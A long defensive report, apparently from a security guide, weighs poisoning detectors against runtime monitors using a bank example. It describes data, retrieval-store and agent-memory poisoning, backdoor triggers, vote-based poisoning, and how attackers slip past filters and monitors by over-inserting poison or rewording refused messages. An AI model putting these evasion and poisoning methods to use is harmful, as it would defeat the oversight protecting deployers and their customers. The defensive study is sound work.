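The 25 poisoned documents left in the training set may have no effect, since even 100 failed to plant the backdoor at any model size in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who expected the filter could insert 2,500 documents so that 250 remained, but that would be ten times as hard as inserting 250.

An adversarial request that the runtime monitor misses can succeed on its own. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past the monitor and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A 90% detection rate could therefore be enough to stop a small poisoning attack but barely delay an attacker who keeps sending requests.

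Both halves of this comparison rest on assumptions that can fail. The documents in one poisoning attack usually resemble one another, so a filter tends to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A 90% detection rate might mean that the filter removes every document in nine attacks out of ten and none in the tenth. The fine-tuning results in earlier sections look more like this than like a filter that removes 90% of the documents in every attack.

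The number of survivors that matters also depends on the attack, since Souly and colleagues needed fewer poisoned examples for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

Repeated attempts at runtime are probably not independent either. Most classifiers give the same message the same score every time, so sending it ten times is no better than sending it once. Attackers who change the message after each refusal may have a better than 65% chance of getting one through, because they learn from the refusals. Even if a message gets past the monitor, the model may still refuse the request.

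If the bank also closes an account after three flagged messages, a thief with one account has only a 27% chance of getting a message through first (1 − 0.9³). But at a false positive rate of 1%, an honest customer who sends 100 messages in a month would have about an 8% chance of being wrongly flagged at least three times. The bank would need a much lower false positive rate, or a clerk to review each case before closing the account.

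A developer who discovers that a runtime monitor missed a jailbreak may be able to block it the same day, but poison that gets past a detector and takes effect stays in the model until someone repairs or replaces it.

### A runtime check for planted triggers

Some runtime monitors check for the effects of poisoning. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) describes one for image classifiers that needs neither the training data nor knowledge of the trigger. It relies on a strong trigger producing the attacker's label whatever else is in the picture.

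1. Blend the incoming image with each of N clean images that the defender has kept for the purpose.
2. Run the model on every blend and compute the entropy of its answer, Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability it gives to label i.
3. Average the results: H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ.
4. Raise an alarm if H is below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold using clean images, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below.

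Suppose the incoming image is a handwritten 8. If it is blended with a 3, the model might give "8" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label "7", the model might give "7" a probability of 0.999 whichever digit is blended in, and the entropy falls to about 0.01 bits.

STRIP reverses the logic of the blurring test for adversarial examples. It alters the image heavily and treats the input as suspicious if the prediction hardly changes.

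Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on digits, small photographs and road signs, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each test. With the false positive rate set at 1%, it missed 1.85% of the digits that carried a small square trigger and none of the triggered images in the other four tests. For road signs, ten blends per image were enough, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the classifier's 4.6. Running a large language model ten extra times for every message would take much more computation.

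For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images, but they didn't test this. At the bank, many honest messages would probably still be classified as routine after a few words were replaced, and the monitor would wrongly flag them because their classification stayed the same. STRIP also appears ineffective against triggers that work only on some classes of input. The contractor's phrase may well be one of these, since all the tampered messages were phone-number requests.

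If a STRIP alarm is correct, the model has a backdoor, and the flagged message in the bank's logs contains the trigger. The bank can search its training data for phrases from that message and may find the other 400.

### Stopping a backdoor without finding it

An output monitor can block a backdoor's effects without detecting the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran a command that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. A monitor that checks commands before they run could stop that command whether it came from a backdoor, an instruction hidden in a web page or an ordinary mistake. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, which model scanners have difficulty recovering.

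However, the alarm doesn't reveal the cause. If the bank treats every blocked reply as a prompt injection, it will discard the message and keep using the model even if it is backdoored. To help find the cause, the bank can replay the logged request, removing one part of the message at a time to see which part changes the answer. It can also run the same request on a model from another developer. Hidden instructions may well work on both models, but a planted phrase should affect only the poisoned one. This comparison provides evidence but not proof, because models also differ in how readily they follow injected instructions.

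Some backdoors produce outputs that an output monitor would not recognise as harmful. For example, "We have passed your message to our general team" is a good reply to most of a bank's customers, and is dangerous only when the customer asked to change a phone number. To catch this, the monitor has to compare the reply with the request and check both against the bank's rules.

### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

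Many assistants look up documents before they answer. A retriever turns the question and every stored document into representations, finds the documents closest to the question, and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can edit one of the bank's help pages could therefore change the assistant's answers the same day, without altering any training examples.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term "knowledge poisoning" for malicious documents, files or memories that someone plants before retrieval and that can go on affecting answers across many queries or sessions. Knowledge poisoning doesn't fit neatly into the usual lists of risks. The 2025 list from OWASP, a community body for web security, has separate entries for prompt injection and for data and model poisoning, as Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*.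 A planted help page fits partly under each entry, because it persists like poisoned data but acts on the model's input.

An attacker needs very little text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five texts for each target question to a store of 2.68 million clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions in one dataset. The retriever had to select each text, and the text had to lead the model to give that answer. They state that the attack leaves the training data of both the model and the retriever untouched, so a poisoning detector that inspects training data would not detect it.

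Prompt-injection detectors also have trouble with these texts, because they contain a false fact and no instruction. Zou and colleagues found that checking for high perplexity was an insufficient defence. *RAGSentinel* (2026) explains that attackers write such documents to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so any defence that checks only surface features of the text depends on features the attacker controls.

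The bank can check a document when it enters the store or when the retriever selects it. Checking at entry resembles poisoning detection, since no customer is waiting and the bank has time to look at who wrote the page. A check after retrieval is a runtime monitor, which has far fewer documents to examine and can compare them with the customer's question. In either case, the problem is easier to fix than poisoned training data because the bank can delete the page without retraining anything.

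*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter between the retriever and the model that runs up to three checks. It re-encodes the retrieved documents with a different encoder, clusters them, and keeps the largest cluster. It also discards documents whose opening nearly repeats the question. In doubtful cases, a language model answers the question without the retrieved documents, and the filter drops documents that strongly contradict that answer.

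In its default setting, which takes about 12 milliseconds per query, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on one dataset, from 87% to 14% on another and from 64% to 4% on a third. Accuracy under attack rose from 13–33% without the filter to 58–76% with it. On the dataset whose questions need several documents, accuracy was still 16 percentage points lower than without an attack, partly because the filter removed useful evidence. Each result comes from 100 questions.

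Attacks designed to evade the filter succeeded more often, 32% of the time on the first dataset. Running the language-model check on every query reduced their success rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds, which is far too long for a customer waiting in an app.

Two of the filter's assumptions may not hold at a bank. Munir and colleagues retrieved 50 documents for each question, so five poisoned ones were a small minority. If the bank's assistant retrieves only five pages, the poisoned ones could be the majority, which the filter keeps. The language-model check also depends on what the model learned in training, but the bank built its store to supply facts missing from that training, such as this month's fees.

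### Poisoned memories

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker who poisons this memory needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary prompt injection must be in the model's input each time it works. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to read an invoice, and a line in it claims that this customer prefers not to receive call-backs. If the assistant saves the claim as a preference, it may skip the call-back months later, when the invoice is no longer in its input.

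In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured both stages on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using 3,240 test cases. They first checked whether the planted content reached the agent's memory, then started a new session and checked whether the content changed the agent's behaviour.

| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reached memory | 34% | 67% |
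| Of those, share that changed a later session | 17% | 65% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES's design, which saves more and loads memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Both agents ran on the same language model, which makes the comparison fairer, but other models might behave differently.

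Other measurements are higher. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that without defences, poisoned memories moved the answers of ten agents to the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. But success rates depend heavily on test conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack's success rates, over 70% on most datasets, came largely from idealised settings.

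Dash and colleagues also tried four prompt-injection defences. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.0% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 43% of attacks that read like ordinary facts. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection rate from 38% to 48%, but also raised its false positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

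Dash and colleagues conclude that the check belongs where the agent writes to its memory. The bank could let its assistant save a customer's preferred language but never a change to a security procedure, however reasonable the wording. It could also store the source of every note, so that a claim from an invoice never carries the same weight as one from the customer. Provenance records for training data use the same ideas. Dash and colleagues propose these measures without testing them, and their best evidence is that the more cautious of the two agents was harder to poison.

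Companies have already tried to poison AI assistants' memories outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make AI assistants remember a business as a trusted source. Most were behind buttons offering to summarise a page. The companies were legitimate businesses seeking publicity, and one sold security products. Microsoft didn't measure how many attempts worked, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

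The recommended responses are mostly runtime measures, such as filtering prompts and searching email and chat logs for links that contain words like "remember" and "trusted source". If users check the assistant's settings, they can also delete entries they don't recognise, which is much easier than removing a backdoor from a model's weights.

### Customer conversations as training data

The bank retrains its model on customers' messages, so a message that reaches the live model today may be in next week's training set. Developers of large assistants also train on users' ratings of answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user with no access to the training data could exploit this by choosing prompts and voting on the model's replies.

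They simulated the process on models with 7 billion parameters. To find the most that such training could do, they first put false statements directly into 10% of a set of 2,000 rated examples. The resulting model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Votes on the model's own replies, over hundreds of interactions, could also plant false facts and insecure coding habits.

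The experiment used far fewer honest ratings than a popular assistant would collect. Hillel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which suggests that more honest ratings might not dilute the attack. That finding comes from a different kind of training, so it does not show that 200 votes would change a model trained on millions.

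A developer can use the runtime monitor's flags to filter this data. In the example of 10 million daily requests, excluding every flagged request would remove 9,000 of the 10,000 malicious ones. It would also remove 99,900 harmless requests, a trivial loss of training data even though blocking those customers at runtime would be a serious problem.

If a runtime monitor stores its scores, the developer can use them to filter training data with a stricter threshold than the one used live. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million requests are malicious, and a lower threshold flags 98% of them along with 10% of the harmless ones. Removing every flagged request would leave only 200 malicious ones in the training set, but would also remove 999,000 harmless ones. That many false alarms would be unacceptable in a live service, where each one blocks a customer's request, but the developer can easily train on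 the harmless requests that remain.

The monitor will miss poison that breaks no rule, such as a vote for a plausible but false answer. Limiting how much each account contributes would help. If the developer used at most five rated conversations per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to contribute 200 poisoned conversations, and the methods providers use to link accounts involved in model extraction might reveal the group.

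A runtime monitor that learns from users' reports can become a target for poisoning, as Gmail's spam filter did. If the bank retrains its fraud monitor on customers' clicks on "this message was harmless", it needs to check those clicks as carefully as any other training data.

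## Which products do each job, and what evidence supports them?

The bank could buy a runtime monitor from a large security company this week, but it would struggle to find a poisoning detector whose seller has published evidence that it detects poisoning. For both kinds of tool, most available figures come from vendors. Some vendors use "backdoor" or "poisoning protection" to mean something much narrower than a buyer would expect.

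Several products have new owners and new names. Palo Alto Networks (2025) bought Protect AI, which made a scanner for model files, and has built it into its Prisma AIRS platform. Check Point bought Lakera and now calls Lakera Guard "Check Point AI Guardrails (Lakera Guard)", according to a data sheet (Check Point, 2026). HiddenLayer, which sells both a model scanner and a runtime monitor, still has one of its founders as chief executive, according to AI Engineer's *AI Security*.

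### Products for training data

The American start-up Hardshell comes closest to selling a poisoning detector, by its own description. CIO Influence's *Hardshell Raises $1.1M to Deliver the Data-Centric Foundation of AI Security* reports that Hardshell's founders want to protect the datasets that models learn from, while most of their competitors monitor finished models. Toolradar's *Hardshell* lists the company as having 2 to 10 employees in February 2026.

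In *AI security platform protecting training data from poisoning and leakage*, the software directory CyberSecTools lists Hardshell's connections to data stores such as Snowflake, Databricks and Google Drive, and claims that it works with different types of data. But neither CIO Influence nor CyberSecTools explains how Hardshell recognises a poisoned example, what the customer gets back or how often the tool is right. In *Hardshell vs Daxa Pebblo (HPE Secure AI Factory)*, the directory calls it one of the few tools that stop attacks at the data layer. It bases that verdict on features, integrations and coverage of a NIST security framework, not on a test with poisoned data.

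SonarSweep has better evidence, but for a different job, cleaning code used to train models. Sonar, which makes code-checking software, launched it as an early-access service in October 2025 (Sonar, 2025). A customer supplies training examples, and SonarSweep repairs known types of bugs and security flaws, removes low-quality examples and returns the cleaned set. Sonar's chief executive, Tariq Shaukat, claims in *Announcing SonarSweep* that the service can fix more than 6,700 types of problems and covers over 35 programming languages.

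Sonar tested the effect of cleaning by fine-tuning models on cleaned and uncleaned data and giving them 4,442 Java assignments. Shaukat reports up to 67% fewer security vulnerabilities and up to 42% fewer bugs after cleaning, with no loss of function. These figures are the best results rather than averages, and the test covered only Java.

The test shows that a model trained on better code can write better code. Shaukat reports no test of whether SonarSweep finds examples planted by an attacker. He cites Anthropic research on malicious training data, presumably the study of 250 documents, but evidence about a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is weak support for a service that repairs faulty code. SonarSweep might well help against an attacker who plants ordinary security flaws, but there is no obvious reason it would flag a trigger phrase in a comment above working code.

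Other products under the same heading have less to do with detecting poisoning. CyberSecTools' *Enkrypt AI Data Risk Audit vs Hardshell* lists Enkrypt AI's Data Risk Audit under "data poisoning protection", but the tool inventories datasets and looks for personal, medical and payment-card data. The directory gives the same label to Daxa Pebblo, an access-control product. Mindgard's *Training Data Poisoning* recommends red-teaming (staging attacks on one's own system), recording where data came from, and using version control.

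Access control can keep a stranger from editing the bank's 20,000 messages, and an inventory can show which batch came from the contractor. Neither would have flagged the batch, because the contractor had permission to supply it and the messages contained the kind of data the bank expected. Red-teaming would expose the backdoor only if a tester happened to use the odd phrase.

Datasig, a more limited open-source tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, produces a compact fingerprint of a dataset. According to Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025), these fingerprints let someone compare two training sets without seeing the raw data in either. That could help the bank confirm what a supplier trained a model on, but a fingerprint can't show that a new dataset contains poison unless there is a known poisoned dataset to compare it with.

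The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that IBM started, implements activation clustering and spectral signatures, along with defences against adversarial examples. It suits images and tables better than free text. Its methods and code are public, which makes it the best-documented option for training data. However, it is designed for specialists, and the bank would have to supply the data and a trained model, choose the settings and interpret the clusters itself.

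### File scanning and backdoor detection

Products that examine finished models are easier to find but also easier to misunderstand, because a vendor who advertises backdoor detection may mean any of the problems below.

| Problem | Where it is | What sets it off | What can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | In the model file, beside the weights | Loading or running the model | A file scanner |
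| Architectural backdoor | In the model's layout, as an extra path from input to output | A trigger in the input | Some file scanners, in some formats |
| Learned backdoor | In the values of the ordinary weights | A trigger in the input | A scanner that tests the model's behaviour or analyses its weights, though not reliably |

Some model files can carry malicious code. According to Spectra Assure's *ML model scan*, files based on pickle, a common way of saving Python objects, can run code while they load. Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF files are meant to hold only model data.

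A safer format doesn't remove every risk. Palo Alto Networks' scanner takes the address of a customer's model and returns a pass or a fail, with a list of violations. The company's *Understanding Model Security Rules* uses a GGUF file as its example of a failed scan. The file fails because the customer hasn't approved the GGUF format and because the template for laying out conversations contains code that would run on the customer's machine.

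The scanner covers most common formats, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats*. It also checks a model's licence and whether Hugging Face has verified the publisher. The publisher check guards against lookalike accounts, such as "facebook-llama" in place of the real "meta-llama". Palo Alto Networks gives no detection rate or false positive rate for the rules.

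One of the rules looks for backdoors, but only architectural ones, which are built into the model's layout. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* gives the example of a bank whose model reads the amount from an image of a cheque. An attacker adds a second path to the model that does nothing until the input contains a trigger, then changes the amount. A person can sometimes spot this path in a diagram of the model drawn by Netron, a free viewer.

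A learned backdoor changes a model's weights without adding a path to its layout. Two copies of the bank's message sorter, one trained with the contractor's 400 messages and one without, differ only in the values of their weights. Palo Alto Networks lists no rule for this case. Its suggested remedies include converting a model to Safetensors, which removes code but copies the weights unchanged, so a learned backdoor would survive.

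HiddenLayer's scanner has similar limits. *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* lists eleven categories, mostly for malicious code and tampered files. Backdoors appear in two of them. "Embedded Payloads" covers malware hidden among a model's numbers, and uses "backdoor" in its older sense of a program that lets an intruder into a computer. "Graph Payload" covers secret behaviour built into the model's layout. HiddenLayer describes all formats as vulnerable to this attack but includes only ONNX files under the category.

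Neither category covers a phrase that a model learned to associate with the label "routine". Yet HiddenLayer's *The Most Comprehensive AI Security Platform* says model scanning looks for "malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and unknown components", which a reader could easily take to include learned backdoors. OPSWAT's *LLM Scanning* also advertises "code & backdoor detection", which refers to embedded payloads, dangerous imports and hidden execution paths.

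OPSWAT's scanner and the open-source scanner ModelAudit never run the model, which is sensible when the file might contain malware but means they can't examine the model's answers. ModelAudit looks for malicious code and "potential backdoor indicators" in model files, according to PyPI's *ModelAudit*. Microsoft's research scanner has to run the model to find a trigger. A few research methods look for learned backdoors in the weights alone, but they compare the weights with those of clean models, which a search for suspicious code doesn't do.

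File scanning is still worth doing, since malicious code can take over the computer that loads the model, and many scanners are free. Protect AI's *ModelScan* is another open-source scanner for unsafe code. JFrog's scanner first flags models that run code while loading, then tries to determine whether that code is malicious. JFrog acknowledges in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that its scanner flags some models that Hugging Face passes, and passes some that Hugging Face flags. The bank could run two scanners and have someone investigate any disagreement. If both pass the file, that is some evidence about its code but almost none about the data used to train the model.

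### Cisco's test of a model's ancestry

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit reads a model's weights to find out where the model came from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they alter the models they download. A publisher may also present a modified copy of someone else's model as original work.

The kit takes two language models (or other models of the transformer type) whose weights the user can download, and gives their relationship a score between 0 and 1. It can also compare a single model with a database of about 150 known ones. It starts with the models' configuration files and, if these don't settle the matter, goes on to the weights. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* describes five measurements, the simplest of which is the cosine between matching sets of weights a and b:

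cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a layer has only two weights, (3, 4), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 3.9). The cosine between the old and new weights is 24.9 / 24.91, or almost 1. If a separately trained model has the weights (4, −3), its cosine with the original is 0. Real layers have millions of weights, so two unrelated models are very unlikely to match by chance.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. Cisco says all four involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from twelve layers to four. If these were all related pairs, as the description suggests, the kit correctly identified 51 of the 55 related pairs (93%) and raised no false alarms. Even then, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 5%, because the test included only 56 unrelated pairs. These are Cisco's own results, but the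 code is public, so anyone can run it on other pairs.

The kit would help the bank most after somebody else had found a problem. If researchers showed that a popular model contained a backdoor, the bank could use the kit to check whether its own model descends from that model. The kit can't find the backdoor itself. Cisco reports that the kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned version in its test, and a version fine-tuned to contain a backdoor would probably look just as closely related to the clean original.

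### Products for live traffic

Microsoft sells Prompt Shields, which checks users' prompts and attached documents for attacks, and Google sells Model Armor, which screens both prompts and responses. Datadog's *AI Guard* also checks an agent's tool calls. Cisco's *AI Defense Documentation* describes a product that examines models before release and then puts guardrails on live traffic.

Meta publishes the weights of its Prompt Guard 2 detectors, so the bank could run one on its own computers without sending customers' messages elsewhere. In Liu's independent tests, the larger version did far better on agent tasks than on an older collection of emails, tables and code.

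Lakera Guard, now Check Point AI Guardrails, is a commercial service with fairly detailed documentation. The customer's software sends it text, which may be a user's message, a document, a tool's response or the description of a new tool. If the service finds a prompt attack, it returns a flag, and the customer's software can then block the text, warn the user or record the event. Lakera's *Prompt Defense* claims coverage of more than 100 languages but describes the detection method only as "a variety of methods".

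According to the same document, the service flags text meant to override a model's instructions or safety training. It doesn't flag "Give me the secret", because that request is harmful only if somebody has given the model a secret. Even if the detector works exactly as Lakera describes, it could fail to protect the bank from a thief who words a phone-number request so that the sorter files it as routine, or from a help page that states the wrong fee. Neither involves an attempt to override the model's instructions.

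ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* gives Lakera's product a detection rate above 98%, a false positive rate below 0.5% and a delay under 50 milliseconds, but describes no test behind these figures. Waibl and colleagues' independent comparison found a false positive rate of 14.4% for prompt injections. Some of their harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so both sets of figures may be accurate for the texts they were measured on. The bank's own false positive rate could fall inside or outside that range.

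HiddenLayer claims that its runtime platform prevents model extraction as well as prompt attacks. A buyer should ask whether it links accounts and tracks them over weeks, because single requests reveal little about extraction. A HiddenLayer data sheet also says the company's products need no access to training data. This helps protect privacy, but a tool without that access can't find the contractor's messages in the bank's files.

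PurpleSec's *For AI Builders & Trainers* goes further and sells PromptShield, a runtime filter, as protection against data poisoning. Such a filter might catch hidden instructions in a training file. A phone-number request with the wrong label contains no instruction to catch. (PurpleSec's PromptShield is a different product from Microsoft's Prompt Shields, and from the research detector called prompt-shield.)

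A table showing which risks a product covers and which it leaves to the customer is more useful to a buyer. Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* has one for the OWASP lists of risks, separating what the runtime guardrails do about each risk from what the customer's own system has to do.

### A test the buyer can run

The bank can get better evidence than any of these vendors offer by planting markers in a copy of its own data. A marker is a harmless example with some of the features of poison, such as a message that mentions an invented savings product and carries the wrong label. The bank doesn't tell the vendor which messages are markers.

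1. Copy the 19,600 messages that the bank's own staff supplied, and split them at random into two halves of 9,800.
2. Run the detector on the first half and set its threshold so that it flags 1% of them, or 98 messages.
3. Mix 200 markers into the second half, run the detector at the same threshold, and count the markers it flags.
4. Repeat step 3 with a different kind of marker, written after the vendor has finished adjusting the tool.
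5. Delete the copy, so that no marker ends up in the real training set.

The results might look like these invented ones.

| Kind of marker | Markers caught (of 200) | Harmless messages flagged (of 9,800) | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented product name, wrong label | 184 | 103 | 92% | 64% |
| Fraud reports that mention gardening, correct label | 5 | 101 | 2.5% | 5% |

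A detector that picked messages at random would flag about 1% of the second set of markers, or two of them, so catching five means very little. This tool finds odd words and wrong labels, but if the bank had stopped testing after the first round, it would have bought the tool as a poisoning detector. Adding 200 markers to 9,800 messages gives a realistic share of 2%. A test with 30% markers would overstate the performance of any tool that works only when poison is common. With 200 markers, the 92% result has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

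If a product returns only a pass or a fail, the buyer can't set its false positive rate. The bank can still measure that rate on the first half and account for it when comparing products.

Lakera similarly recommends evaluating its runtime monitor, Lakera Guard, on both attack examples and the customer's own normal traffic. Lakera's *Baselining Performance Metrics* describes how to label each text and calculate the detection and false positive rates. It also warns that trial customers have a monthly request limit, which a bank with 20,000 messages to check might exceed.

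The attack examples need more care than the normal traffic. Lakera's *Evaluation Datasets* suggests public collections, one of which has only 79 prompts. A detector that caught 75 of them would score 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 98%. A vendor may also have trained on a public collection. Mozilla.ai chose BIPIA as a test set in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, and Liu found BIPIA in PIGuard's training data. At least one round should therefore use attacks the bank has written itself.

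To test the monitor, the bank could hide a harmless instruction in some old invoices, such as a request to end the summary with the word "teapot". This test may slightly understate the monitor's performance. Liu found that detectors often miss injections that ask for something harmless, so a low score doesn't prove that the monitor would miss a demand for money. The bank could add a second set of invoices that ask for a fake transfer, using a test copy of the assistant that has no access to real accounts.

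To test a model scanner, the bank can train two small models to sort messages, one on clean data and one on data in which an invented word always appears with the label "lost card". It should first check that the word changes the second model's answers, then give both models to the vendor without saying which is which. A file scanner will pass both, because neither contains malicious code. A scanner that can detect learned backdoors should flag only the second, and the bank would need to repeat the test with several pairs to rule out a lucky guess.

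## When should a developer put each first?

A tool that passes the bank's tests may still be the wrong one to buy first, and few developers can pay for every control at once. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* advises weighing a control's cost against how well it works and how serious the risk is, then starting with the highest risks and the cheapest effective measures. As a formula:

value per dollar = (p × L × r) / C

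Here p is the number of attacks the developer expects in a year without the control (a probability, if attacks are rare). L is the loss per attack, r is the share of that loss the control removes, and C is the control's yearly cost.

### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. The last column shows the same developer after it starts accepting training data from anyone.

| | Runtime monitoring | Poisoning detection | Poisoning detection, open contributors |
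|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks a year | 50 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Loss from each | $10,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Share of loss removed | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Loss avoided a year | $300,000 | $40,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost a year | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss avoided per dollar | 3 | 0.8 | 6 |

At first, when the chance of poisoning is 2%, the developer should buy the monitor, because the detector would cost more than it saves. Once strangers can contribute data, the chance rises to 15% and the detector should come first, because it saves $6 per dollar spent, compared with $3 for the monitor. The detector saves more than it costs when the chance of poisoning is above 2.5%, and it saves more per dollar than the monitor when the chance is above 7.5%. The developer therefore only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 7.5%.

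Even that is partly a guess, since nobody has confirmed a deliberate poisoning of a deployed language model. OWASP suggests considering how easily attackers can reach the system, what they would gain, how many there are, and how likely they are to get caught.

Incident records are of limited help here. OWASP collected 7,714 real incidents for its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by those incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies already defend against it heavily, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That explanation is plausible but hard to test, and prompt injection may instead do less damage than practitioners fear. A developer that already has a monitor should count both blocked and successful attacks when estimating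 p, or the estimate will be too low.

The share of loss removed, r, is just as uncertain, and it isn't the same as the detection rate. TraceGuard once removed most of the poison without stopping the attack, so r was about zero. If the detector in the last column removed 5% of the loss instead of 40%, it would avoid $37,500 a year, or $0.75 for each dollar spent, and the monitor would come first again. A developer can roughly estimate r by planting markers in a copy of the data, but the estimate applies only to poison that resembles the markers.

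The cost has to include false alarms. If the monitor wrongly blocks 25,000 requests a year, and each one costs $4 in staff time and lost business, false alarms add $100,000. That brings the total cost to $200,000 and lowers the value to 1.5 per dollar.

The developer should also recalculate after each purchase, because the controls overlap. A monitor that blocks dangerous commands will block some that come from a backdoor. If the monitor prevents a third of the poisoning loss in the last column, the detector's value drops from 6 to 4.

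Cheap partial measures often do well under this rule. Hashing the training data might cost $1,000 a year and remove only 2% of the poisoning risk. At a 2% chance of attack, that avoids $2,000 in expected losses a year, or $2 per dollar spent, compared with $0.80 for the detector.

The formula treats a 2% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $100,000. A small company that couldn't survive the larger loss might reasonably buy the detector anyway, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

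### Six developers

| Developer | First control | Second control | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on another firm's model | Runtime monitor | Assurances from the supplier | Outsiders can edit documents the model retrieves, so checks on those documents come first |
| Fine-tunes on customer or crowdsourced data | Provenance, limits per contributor and a poisoning detector | Runtime monitor | Contributors are few and vetted, or the detector fails the marker test |
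| Downloads open weights | Hash, publisher check and file scan | Runtime monitor | The publisher is unknown, so a backdoor scan comes second |
| Pretrains on web data | Provenance, hashes and source filtering | Runtime monitor | The developer releases only the weights, so backdoor tests come second |
| Runs a closed, safety-critical classifier | Poisoning detector | Check on sensor inputs | Outsiders can affect what the sensors record |
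| Sells access to a valuable model | Account-level monitoring for extraction | Checks on user conversations before training on them | One harmful answer could cost more than a copied model, so a jailbreak monitor comes first |

A developer using **another firm's model** can't see the training data and usually can't see the weights, so a poisoning detector has almost nothing to examine. OWASP recommends requiring such controls of the supplier and checking the evidence, but notes that providers tend to disclose little about their defences. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests asking for formal certification that a model is free from known compromised data, though this wouldn't rule out an undiscovered backdoor.

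The value of a runtime monitor depends on what the model can do. In one of OWASP's examples, a company worries only about leaks, and its system cannot send data to an attacker, so prompt injection remains a theoretical threat. Removing a permission the assistant doesn't need may take less work than monitoring how the assistant uses it.

**Customer or crowdsourced data.** The last column of the worked example describes this developer. Filters have caught little of the subtler poison, so the developer should first pay for recording who supplied each example and limiting how many each person can supply. The bank's risk is lower because it hired one known contractor. Its chance of poisoning is probably nearer 2% than 15%, so it would fund the monitor first.

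**Open weights.** Attackers can fine-tune an existing model on poisoned data and pass it on, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns. Verifying the hash and publisher and scanning the file for malicious code takes minutes and costs almost nothing, so these checks come first even though they can't find a learned backdoor. Scanning for backdoors takes more work and has worked only in narrow tests. If a model's publisher is unknown, choosing a different model often takes less work than scanning it.

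**Web data.** Attackers can poison some public datasets by taking over enough expired web addresses. The NSA guidance puts the price at about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one collection of image-text pairs. It also cites an analysis that found attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing their edits to its regular snapshots. Hashes protect against the first attack, and taking snapshots at unpredictable times makes the second harder.

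Pages copied by a crawler have no trusted original to compare them with, so the agencies suggest accepting an item, such as an image and its caption, only if it appears on many separate sites. This would make poisoning harder, but it would also discard most of what makes a web corpus useful, because most pages contain something that appears nowhere else. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it.

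A company that pretrains a model and also runs a popular service may avoid more loss per dollar with a runtime monitor than with data controls, because attacks on the service are frequent. The data controls still come first in time, since the company can't apply them to a model it has already trained.

**A closed classifier.** Suppose a ship's computer uses images from a sealed camera to decide when to close a watertight door. Outsiders can't send it requests, but somebody could have tampered with its training images. Activation clustering and similar methods suit this case because the training set is small and labelled. If tampering has a 1% chance of causing a $40 million loss in a year, a $50,000 detector that removes half the risk avoids $4 of expected loss per dollar spent. If an adversarial input has a 0.1% chance of causing the same loss, a $100,000 input monitor that removes 60% of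 the risk avoids only $0.24 per dollar, so the detector comes first. If passengers could hold things up to the camera and the chance rose to 2%, the monitor would avoid $4.80 per dollar and come first.

Motive matters as well as access. In OWASP's example, a patient who sends in a photograph of a skin condition normally has no reason to fool the model, unless a false diagnosis would bring compensation.

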